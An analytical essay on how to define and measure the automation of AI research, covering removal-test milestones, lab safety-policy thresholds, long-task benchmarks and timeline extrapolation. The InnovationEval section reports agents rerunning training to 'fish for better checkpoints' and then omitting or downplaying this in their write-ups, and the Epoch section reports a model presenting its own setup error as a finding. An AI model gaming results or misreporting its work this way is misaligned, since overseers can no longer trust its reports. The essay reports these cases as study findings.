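Cotra defines three milestones that apply to any part of the economy. Adequacy is the first point at which machines alone produce anything at all. Parity is the first point at which losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. Supremacy is the first point at which output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only hinders a computer. Applying these to AI research and AI production gives six milestones. AI production means everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories, the makers of factory equipment, and power plants.

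| | Condition | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | $R > 0$ | AI alone makes some progress in AI research, however slowly | AI alone keeps some production going, however badly |
| Parity | $R > S$ | research would slow more without the AI than without the people | production would fall more without the AI than without the people |
| Supremacy | $R > 100\%$ | research would speed up without people | production would rise without people |

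Parity can come long before machines are good at working alone. If farmers without machines could grow 5% of today's harvest, the machines would reach parity once they could grow 6% without farmers, even though removing the farmers would still cause a famine.

Whether AI counts as adequate depends on how long we wait. In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI agents left alone with AI research would probably get stuck within weeks. If they kept up the normal pace for four weeks and then stopped, $R$ would be 100% over the first month and 8% over the first year. They would pass if they only had to produce something, although they might just have finished what people had already planned. Cotra also considered that tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might instead advance the field a little over several years. Nobody would notice, because no company would hand its research to AI that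 was barely adequate.

The production milestones require far more, because they include physical work. In the full post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, AI production supremacy implies that people would be worse than useless at practically any physical goal with a measurable outcome, such as mining ore or sending something to space. AI production adequacy is roughly the point at which AI could survive without us. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this point is nearly imminent, while the technology writer Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never come. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but have never written down. Tacit knowledge is also a large part of what the scope ladder's upper rungs require.

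For an earlier set of predictions, Cotra had defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point at which firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%, which means $R$ above 75%. Cotra calls this "a pretty arbitrary threshold" and places it somewhat beyond parity, but whether it is depends on $S$. If the company could keep up 80% of its pace without AI, an $R$ of 75% would still fall short of parity. Cotra says that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

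### Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has its own sequence of milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder (AC) as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather give up its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is close to Cotra's parity, applied only to coding.

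Like parity, it doesn't require AI to do well without people. If AI makes engineers $u$ times as productive, then without it they produce $1/u$ of the current output, so the AI only has to beat that:

$$R > \frac{1}{u}$$

When AI doubles engineers' output, it qualifies only if it can produce more than 50% of the combined output alone. At 20x, the uplift at which Kokotajlo's simple model places AC, it needs to produce only more than 5%. The AI would then still qualify if removing the engineers cut the company's coding output by almost 95%. Lifland and colleagues presumably have a more capable system in mind, but the definition alone doesn't require one.

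A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the test from coding to research, which includes deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The human team is therefore stronger than in the AC comparison, which includes only the engineers the company already employs. Neither definition includes people and AI working together, so a company might prefer a SAR to the world's best researchers and still get more done by employing both.

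Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work, including law, medicine and management as well as AI research. It is defined by a comparison of performance instead of a removal test, like the upper levels of DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". TED-AI doesn't require robots that can run a chip factory, so it could arrive before AI production adequacy.

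### AI research thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have written similar milestones into their safety policies, which call for more precautions when a model crosses a threshold. The most recent versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April; and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

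| Policy | Threshold for AI research | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research scientists and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research | ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and Risk Reports that outsiders review |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | sufficient safeguards before release |
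| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | the use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
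| Google, automation level 1 | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | security level 4, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Google recommends these levels for the whole industry but may use a lower one itself if it judges its existing security adequate.

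Anthropic's replacement test and Google's automation level are both defined by removing the people, but they differ in how much the AI can cost and how many people it must replace. If a research team costs \$10 million a year and AI could do its work for \$40 million, the AI would be cheap enough for Anthropic's test but not for Google's. Anthropic also requires AI to replace all its researchers at once. AI that could do any one team's work might meet Google's definition even if people still coordinated the teams.

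The tests of speed are closer to removing the AI, because they use the company's own past as a substitute for a company without it. Anthropic explains "double" with an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold speedup would be a gain of about 59,000-fold. The two companies measure progress differently, but OpenAI's Critical threshold is clearly much higher.

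Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet Anthropic's test, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was ambiguous on this point. An older threshold concerned AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

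Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. The current version still commits the company to delay development as needed if it has a model over the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Google's policy restricts release and risky internal use but doesn't require a safety case for further development.

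An OpenAI model has already reached Critical, though in cybersecurity rather than AI research. OpenAI responded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, by requiring stronger safeguards for release. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further than the written policy, proposing structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The definition of the self-improvement threshold has had less attention. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company doesn't say how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from existing systems that are superhuman at narrow tasks. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the safety report for GPT-5.5. Because the term is so vague, an outside evaluator would have to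 define it before testing anything.

### Anthropic crosses its threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces this decision through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In an earlier filing, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. The next day, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

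Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows this, since Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. Outsiders had already suggested that the company might be past the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded on 6 November that the doubling had already happened.

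But a doubling of speed doesn't show that Anthropic could do without its researchers. Very good tools could double the pace of research and still leave $R$ at zero, as they have in farming. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI R&D, although AI was automating some parts of it. The difference could reflect the companies themselves or how each assessment was done.

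### What removal tests catch

In the imaginary research team from the automation levels, AI led 60% of the work if every task counted equally, but people still chose the experiments. If the people left and the AI chose useless experiments, $R$ would be close to zero.

A removal test also covers work that nobody has put on a list. A researcher may notice over lunch that two groups are building parts that won't fit together, or persuade a third group to drop a project that isn't making progress. Neither is likely to be listed as a task, but both affect output. The test also covers domain intuition, and a company doesn't need to define or measure that intuition to find out how badly it would cope without it.

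### Why the answer is hard to pin down

The answer depends on how much warning people get before they leave. If they get none, everything they haven't written down is lost. Given a year, they could record their reasons, simplify the systems and train the agents on their past decisions, so $R$ might be much higher. Companies that lost their AI would adapt too, by hiring people or dropping work that only made sense with thousands of agents. Unless a milestone's definition includes how long the company has to reorganise, the milestone could have several dates.

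Who leaves also matters, because under each definition the people who remain could do some of the missing work, and the AI would get credit for it. AC removes only the software engineers, leaving the researchers, many of whom can program well enough to direct agents. Cotra's earlier definition removes all the technical staff. Anthropic's replacement test covers research scientists and research engineers, but not the people who keep the data centres running or decide what the company should build.

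Costs can change the result even when output is the same. If a lab spends \$4 billion a year on computing and \$1 billion on staff, and its AI could keep up 80% of its output alone, removing the staff would cut both output and costs by a fifth, leaving output per dollar unchanged. If the lab spent the saved \$1 billion on computing, total output might recover as well. Cotra's chess example compares games won per dollar, and by that standard the lab is just at the threshold for supremacy, though it is well short by total output.

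Another problem is that some progress in AI research comes from buying more computers. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and better algorithms contribute equally. If the AI could run larger and larger training runs but never discovered anything, the lab would still keep half its progress, for an $R$ of 50%. To reach Cotra's 75%, the AI would need to supply only half the usual progress in algorithms. A company could therefore meet that definition of full automation with AI that was much less productive at research than the people it replaced. Counting only progress in algorithms would avoid this, but the two sources of progress are difficult to separate in practice.

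### What could stand in for the experiment

The most direct substitute is to remove people from one project at a time. A company could pick two similar research projects, let people work on only one, and compare the results after a month. Repeating this over longer periods would show when agents get stuck, which would help distinguish adequacy from a few weeks of carrying out plans that people left behind. Safety monitoring could continue on both projects. The trial would still overstate what the AI can do alone, because its agents could reuse ideas and tools from the human-led projects around them. Owen and Bye ran a small version of this test, in which agents working alone achieved 15% of a published technique's improvement. The result measures what agents get done without people, but it doesn't imply an $R$ of 15% for a whole lab.

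Removing the AI is easier than removing the people, and outages do it for a few hours. But deliberate trials are getting harder to run. Lifland and colleagues report that when METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up developers, people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Surveying staff is easier, but the answers may not be very informative. When Anthropic cited a survey of its employees in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the survey. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

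The best available measurement is probably METR's outside assessment of Anthropic, which found that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Without AI, Anthropic would keep about 59% of its current pace, so its AI would reach parity only if it could maintain more than that without the researchers. The true threshold may be lower, because AI was already helping with some of the work during METR's baseline period, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. All of these estimates concern $S$, and nobody has published a comparable estimate of $R$ for an AI company.

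## Tests of whole projects, upkeep and judgment

An AI company is unlikely to stop its researchers' work to find out what its models can do alone, but an evaluator can give an agent a whole job and grade the result. In 2026, several groups did this with jobs much larger than a single feature. Their agents rebuilt complete programs, repeatedly changed one codebase to meet a long series of requirements, or tried to do research.

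### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests how large a software project an AI can complete by itself. The agent gets a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, compression tools, programming language interpreters and bioinformatics software.

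The new program has to print exactly what the original prints on hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The agent can check its work against the visible tests at any time. About a third of the tests are hidden, so it can't succeed by storing a table of the right answers. Scoring happens in a separate environment without the original program, so the agent's code can't run the original to get its output. Epoch AI also ran a trial in which it told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

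Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The model took 14 hours and used \$251 of computing. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and \$100 an hour, the engineer would take 6 to 49 times as long and cost 30 to 270 times as much. The ranges are wide because nobody has timed an engineer on the whole job. The best rebuilt version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. It failed on a rarely used command for editing dates, so gotree doesn't count as solved under the strict rule.

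The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the best score as 56%, also from Opus 4.7, and reports that every model failed the most complex tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The 56% dates from the middle of 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard aren't directly comparable with those in the original paper, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

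The main weakness is that most of the targets are open-source programs, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. The grading also ignores the structure of the new code. The agent has to design it, which is more than translating line by line, but a tangled program gets full marks if its output is right. The same is true of any test that compares only behaviour, such as *ProgramBench*, in which agents rebuild 200 open-source projects from the compiled program and its documentation.

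### Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent

Companies have also used agents to rewrite software that people depend on. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The project had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. That averages about 34 lines a minute around the clock, too fast for the engineer to have read them all carefully.

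GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about \$120,000, or 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

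These cases are more realistic than MirrorCode but harder to interpret. Nobody did the same rewrite without AI for comparison, and the estimate of the time saved at GitHub comes from the engineer who led the work. Lines of code are a rough measure of size, since an agent may write more of them than a person would. People supervised both projects, so neither shows what the agents would have produced alone. The agents that moved Bun could also consult the old source code, which MirrorCode withholds.

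### Why a rewrite is easier to check than a new design

Suppose the subscription company moves its billing system to another programming language. It can run last year's invoices through both the old and new programs and compare the results, so every past invoice serves as a test that nobody has to write.

Having so many tests makes rare faults much easier to find. If a fault affects a share $\varepsilon$ of invoices, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen tests all miss it is

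$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a fault affects one invoice in 1,000, a set of 100 tests has a 90% chance of missing it, while a set of 10,000 old invoices has about a one in 22,000 chance of missing it. An agent can compare its results with the old invoices after every change and correct most of its own mistakes without asking anyone.

If the company is designing annual plans for the first time, it has no old invoices for them, so someone has to decide the refund rules and then write tests that enforce them. The tests are likely to miss whatever the designer overlooked, especially if one agent writes both the design and the tests.

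Even in a rewrite, comparing the two programs' outputs doesn't show whether the new code is secure or easy to change, and it treats the old program's bugs as correct. Successful rewrites are therefore strong evidence that agents can do very large verifiable tasks, but weaker evidence that they can choose what to build, which is also part of project-level work.

### Where the 80% and 38% come from

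Testing whether code is easy to change requires changing it repeatedly. Writers often report that agents score over 80% on isolated tasks but under 38% when they keep developing one codebase. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) presents these figures as success rates and credits a benchmark called EvoClaw. The original study appears to be *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author and results, so EvoClaw is probably an earlier name for it. The top score in *SWE-Milestone* is 38.03%, but this is not a success rate.

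Deng and colleagues grouped real changes from part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone is a coherent piece of development that touched 27 files on average. An AI studied the original changes and wrote the requirements, which human experts checked. Some milestones build on others, so the agent receives a new one only after submitting the ones it depends on. In the isolated version, the agent starts each milestone from the real project's code. In the continuous version, it starts from the code it has produced so far, including any mistakes.

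The score combines two measures. If a milestone has $N$ tests for new behaviour, and the agent makes $F$ of them pass but breaks $B$ tests that passed before, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{F+1}{F+B+1}$$

and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,200 for existing behaviour. If an agent passes 12 of the new tests and breaks 20 old ones, its recall is 71% and its precision is 39%, for a score of 51%, even though 99.7% of the old tests still pass. The scoring penalises breaking existing behaviour heavily because a company with paying customers would also be strict about it.

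Claude Opus 4.6 had the best continuous scores, 38.03% in the agent software OpenHands and 36.29% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The share of milestones that agents completed without failing any test was much lower. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share, at 13.4%. Most of the milestones that agents completed came early in a project. The gap between the two versions was widest on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated milestones and 21.1% in the continuous version.

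The agents added new features at a fairly steady rate, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them. In a closer look at Opus 4.6, the most common cause was faulty logic in the right part of the code, and some faults prevented later tests from running. Partway through a project, agents typically needed up to 17% fewer steps than on the same milestones in isolation, because they already knew the code, so forgetting doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. Later in the project they needed more steps, as they tried to recover from earlier mistakes.

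The fall from 80% to 38% may still exaggerate how much worse the agents' work became. A fault that the agent never repairs seems to count against it again at each later milestone. If 50 old tests stay broken, an agent that then does a 17-test milestone perfectly scores only 42%. This is reasonable, because users would keep suffering from the fault too, but a few early errors could account for much of the drop. The original developers also wrote the later tests for their own code, so an agent that made different but sensible early choices might fail some of them, although the written requirements are meant to prevent this. Scores from human engineers on the continuous version would help show how much of the drop is due to the agents.

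All the models in the study date from early 2026 or before. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 scored about ten points more than Opus 4.5, a large gain for one generation, so the best current models would probably score well above 38%. It would be more useful to know whether the gap between the isolated and continuous versions has narrowed than to know their scores.

*SWE-EVO* (2025) divides a program's history by release, combining all the changes between two releases into one large task. This tests whether an agent can coordinate many changes, but each task starts from a clean codebase, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Deng and colleagues describe two benchmarks that come closer to testing upkeep. SWE-CI has agents make a series of small changes while showing them the correct tests, and SlopCodeBench measures how a program's structure deteriorates as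 an agent extends its own code.

Even the continuous test is shorter and simpler than real upkeep. An average run through one project took between 2 and 19 hours, and the agent did not have to deal with customer complaints or changes to a payment provider's rules. Its requirements also came from a plan that real developers had already carried out, so it never had to abandon a feature that turned out to be a bad idea.

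### Inventing a training technique

Research projects don't even come with requirements. InnovationEval, the test in which agents reached 15% of a published technique's improvement, covers the whole process from finding an idea to analysing the results. Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent something as good as that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for AI training.

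Only Sol's method beat the baseline. It achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A manager who trusted either write-up might have spent more computing time on a method that did very little.

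GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper, but this helped less than one would expect. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the paper's results, so part of the difficulty must be in carrying out an idea.

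The test covers only one technique so far. It is also harder on the agents than it looks, because it compares them with SDPO, a human idea that worked well enough to publish, and many don't. Giving several researchers the same starting code and computing time would show how often people succeed, and many of them might also fall short of SDPO.

### Ordinary work at a research group

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's regular work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of tasks in five categories that includes planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Their score is the share of items they meet on a rubric based on what Epoch AI expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

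All the work behind that average would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to copy, but its chart was so crowded that it was hard to read. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

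Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete. Suppose a rubric has 20 items, all essential, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per item, it would almost never produce acceptable work. At 90%, it would do so 12% of the time, and at 97%, 54%. The score could therefore rise for a long while without saving anyone much effort, and then many tasks could become automatable at about the same time.

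The collection also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the focus on what models can't yet do, but it means the average score could stay near 65% however much of the staff's work AI takes over. The share of open software requests that AI can resolve has the same limitation. The scores also come from one small organisation and may not apply elsewhere.

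### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November update, best known for its time horizons, also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Accounts of the result differ. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. Faisal also writes that none was good enough to use, but quotes METR as rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

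METR's wording is more informative than simply calling the designs useless, because it shows that the models improved. The accounts may also be compatible, since a design could be just good enough to pass as a proposal and still need too much work for anyone to adopt it. But a borderline rating on one kind of task is weak evidence that models can plan research.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't check such scores against the truth, so they were presumably compared with human judgments. If so, a model could lose marks for noticing a flaw that the human experts had missed.

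According to Faisal, METR acknowledges that it has few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The ratings on evaluation design are also ordinal, so going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar in a year is progress but can't be converted into a doubling time. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

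### Slow and unclear feedback

The percentages from these tests measure different things, so they can't show that one kind of work is harder than another. It is more useful to look at what an agent can find out while it is still working.

| Test | What the agent can check as it works | What the result measures | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | its output against the original program's | programs reproduced exactly | 56% |
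| SWE-Milestone, continuous | whichever tests it chooses to run | new features added and old ones kept working | 38% |
| InnovationEval | a noisy score after each training run | share of a published technique's gain | 15% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | code and data, but not whether the staff would accept the work | rubric items met | 65% |
| METR's evaluation design | very little until the staff score it | staff ratings | "borderline above the bar" |

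Comparisons within a single set of tests are safer. Models did better on the clearly defined parts of Epoch AI's work than on the open-ended parts, and METR found them weaker at judgment than at coding. Agents did far better on Deng and colleagues' milestones when each started from sound code than when an unnoticed mistake could cause problems several milestones later. In all three, results are weaker where feedback is slow or unclear.

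Quick feedback could help agents notice a mistake at once and try again, and it could help developers train models on tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with the benefit to training. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have focused their training. It didn't find the same speedup on WeirdML V2, where models have no access to outside tools, although there was too little early data to be confident. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

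If models do well mainly because they can try again, companies could get more out of today's models by building better tests for them. If training matters more, those tests won't help much until developers find ways to train models on judgment. Running MirrorCode with and without access to the original program and the visible tests would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the documentation alone is detailed enough to make the task possible, any drop in the score would show how much the agents rely on retrying.

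A lack of feedback doesn't explain every failure. The agents in SWE-Milestone could run tests at any time, but GPT-5.2-Codex rarely did. The agents in InnovationEval had a clear score to improve, and they used some of their computing time to collect lucky results. Astra had evidence that its own settings had ruined 22% of its runs, but misread it. A good researcher looks for feedback when none arrives and is suspicious of results that look too convenient.

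### Prompts, budgets and scaffolds

Models might do better with better prompts, larger budgets or stronger scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and manages its context). This is a strong objection to results on whole projects. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks allow only about \$1 to \$10 of computing per task, even when a person would need weeks. A \$10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at 4% of the spending it needed. A run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days without human help and cost \$2,600.

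More time and money made less difference in tests of upkeep. OpenHands allowed agents up to 3,000 steps on each milestone and restarted them automatically when a session ended. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged almost 19 hours per project in OpenHands and about 8 hours in OpenAI's own software, but scored 2.4 points lower in OpenHands. Gemini 3 Pro cost \$115 per project and did no better than Gemini 3 Flash, which cost \$12.

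However, these scaffolds were all general-purpose, and a company could build one for upkeep. Many software teams automatically block any change that breaks an existing test. In SWE-Milestone, the agent can submit its work and move on no matter what it has broken. Requiring it to repair the damage first might raise the same model's score considerably. Deng and colleagues also found that agents that read more of the code tended to score higher, as did agents that tested their changes regularly but not excessively. This may be because better models already work this way, but telling a weaker model to do the same would be an easy way to check.

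The objection is less convincing for research. The agents in InnovationEval had generous budgets, and when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper in a separate trial, it still didn't match the original result. A stricter prompt could require agents to report every rerun, and a second agent could check that they had, but this would make the reports more honest without improving the method. A larger team of agents might find better methods by trying many more ideas, but someone would still have to pick the good ones.

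### What a test of domain intuition would need

None of these tests directly measures domain intuition across projects. MirrorCode and InnovationEval test one project at a time, and SWE-Milestone follows an agent within a single codebase. Epoch AI's and METR's tasks require judgment, but they don't show whether an agent learned it from earlier projects.

Some tests of continual learning come closer. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes a benchmark with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. The agent gets corrections and has to adapt to a workplace's rules. *EvoClawBench* (2026), which is separate from EvoClaw, uses 100 tasks to test whether agents can turn their own past runs into reusable skills. *ScienceClaw* (2026) has a benchmark with one research task in each of 23 disciplines, and checks whether an agent still does well on tasks it has seen before. These benchmarks measure learning from experience,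 but they don't test whether an engineer building a third billing system has learned from the failures of the first two.

A direct test would need several finished projects in one field, with records of what went wrong years later. The agent would work through some of them, including how they turned out, and then read the original plans for a project at another company. For each major design decision $i$, it would give a probability $p_i$ that the team had to replace that part within two years. If $o_i$ is 1 when the team did replace it and 0 when it didn't, a standard measure of the agent's error over $n$ decisions is the Brier score:

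$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose 20 of 100 decisions turned out badly. An agent that knows only this average and predicts a 20% chance of a bad outcome every time has an error of 0.16. An agent that predicts 60% for 25 decisions, 15 of which turned out badly, and 7% for the rest has an error of about 0.11. To isolate the effect of experience, the evaluators would compare the same model's error with and without the earlier projects. They would also test a copy that had studied projects in an unrelated field, in case the model had only learned how such tests work. Engineers with one, five and fifteen years' experience could make the same predictions, so that the model's scores could be compared with theirs.

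The test has to use past projects because a team that follows a good warning may prevent the failure that would have proved it right. But if a public project's problems have been known for two years, they are probably described in current models' training data. If the project is too recent for that, nobody knows yet which decisions were bad. Private records would solve this problem, and large software companies have plenty of old design documents and outage reports. An AI company could start with its own if it kept them out of its training data.

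## How rungs are turned into dates

A test shows which rung AI systems have reached, not when they will reach the next one. To get a date, forecasters pick a quantity they can measure, decide what value counts as the rung, and extend the trend until it reaches that value. If the quantity is now $x_0$, the rung is at $x^*$, and the quantity doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{x^*}{x_0}$$

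Most arguments are about $d$, perhaps because anyone can see it on a chart. The choice of $x^*$ can matter just as much, and usually no measurement settles it.

### From two hours to 100 person-years

In late 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about two hours. Newman, in the Second Thoughts essay that compares Writely with Scalyr, argued that AI won't fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 200,000 hours, or about 16 doublings from two hours. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, AI would reach that level around the start of 2035. Newman added a few years for the step from 50% success to full competence, which moved the date to the late 2030s. A four-month doubling time, for which there was some early evidence, gave a date in the early 2030s.

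The horizon reached a working week of 40 hours in the fall of 2026. At seven months per doubling, it would not have done so until 2028. The 200,000-hour rung is 12.3 doublings above 40 hours. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports, the horizon would reach that rung 44 months after November 2026, in mid-2030.

| Rung (50% horizon) | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 196 days each |
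|---|---|---|---|
| one person-month | 2.1 | mid-2027 | end of 2027 |
| one person-year | 5.6 | mid-2028 | end of 2029 |
| 100 person-years | 12.3 | mid-2030 | mid-2033 |

Newman says people making this kind of forecast set the rung at anywhere from one month to 100 person-years or more. At the recent pace, that choice alone moves the date by three years.

The top figure may also be too high for the project it describes. METR's horizon measures serial labour, but Scalyr's 100 person-years came from dozens of engineers working in parallel for ten years. If we count only the ten years, the rung is 20,000 hours and the date becomes earlier, mid-2029. AI research may require an even shorter horizon. The language-model researcher who commented on Newman's essay expected AI to be able to automate medium-sized projects by 2028, the kind a lab gives to two or three people for three to six months.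 Such projects take 1,000 to 3,000 hours of work, and at the recent pace the horizon would pass through that range between April and October 2028.

### Which horizon and which trend

These dates all use a 50% success rate. If a rung requires 80% and the slope of METR's curve is average, today's horizon is 8 hours instead of 40. Reaching the rung then takes 2.3 more doublings, or about eight more months.

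The set of tasks matters more. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to verify and need little novel thinking than on METR's tasks, and says that more than 100 times is plausible. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. Starting from the easily verified tasks makes every date about 16 months earlier, while starting from the randomly picked ones makes every date four to six months later. For a project like Scalyr, the randomly picked tasks are surely the better starting point.

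By comparison, errors in METR's timings matter little. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the mid-2030 date by about four months. A 10% change in the doubling time would also move it by about four months.

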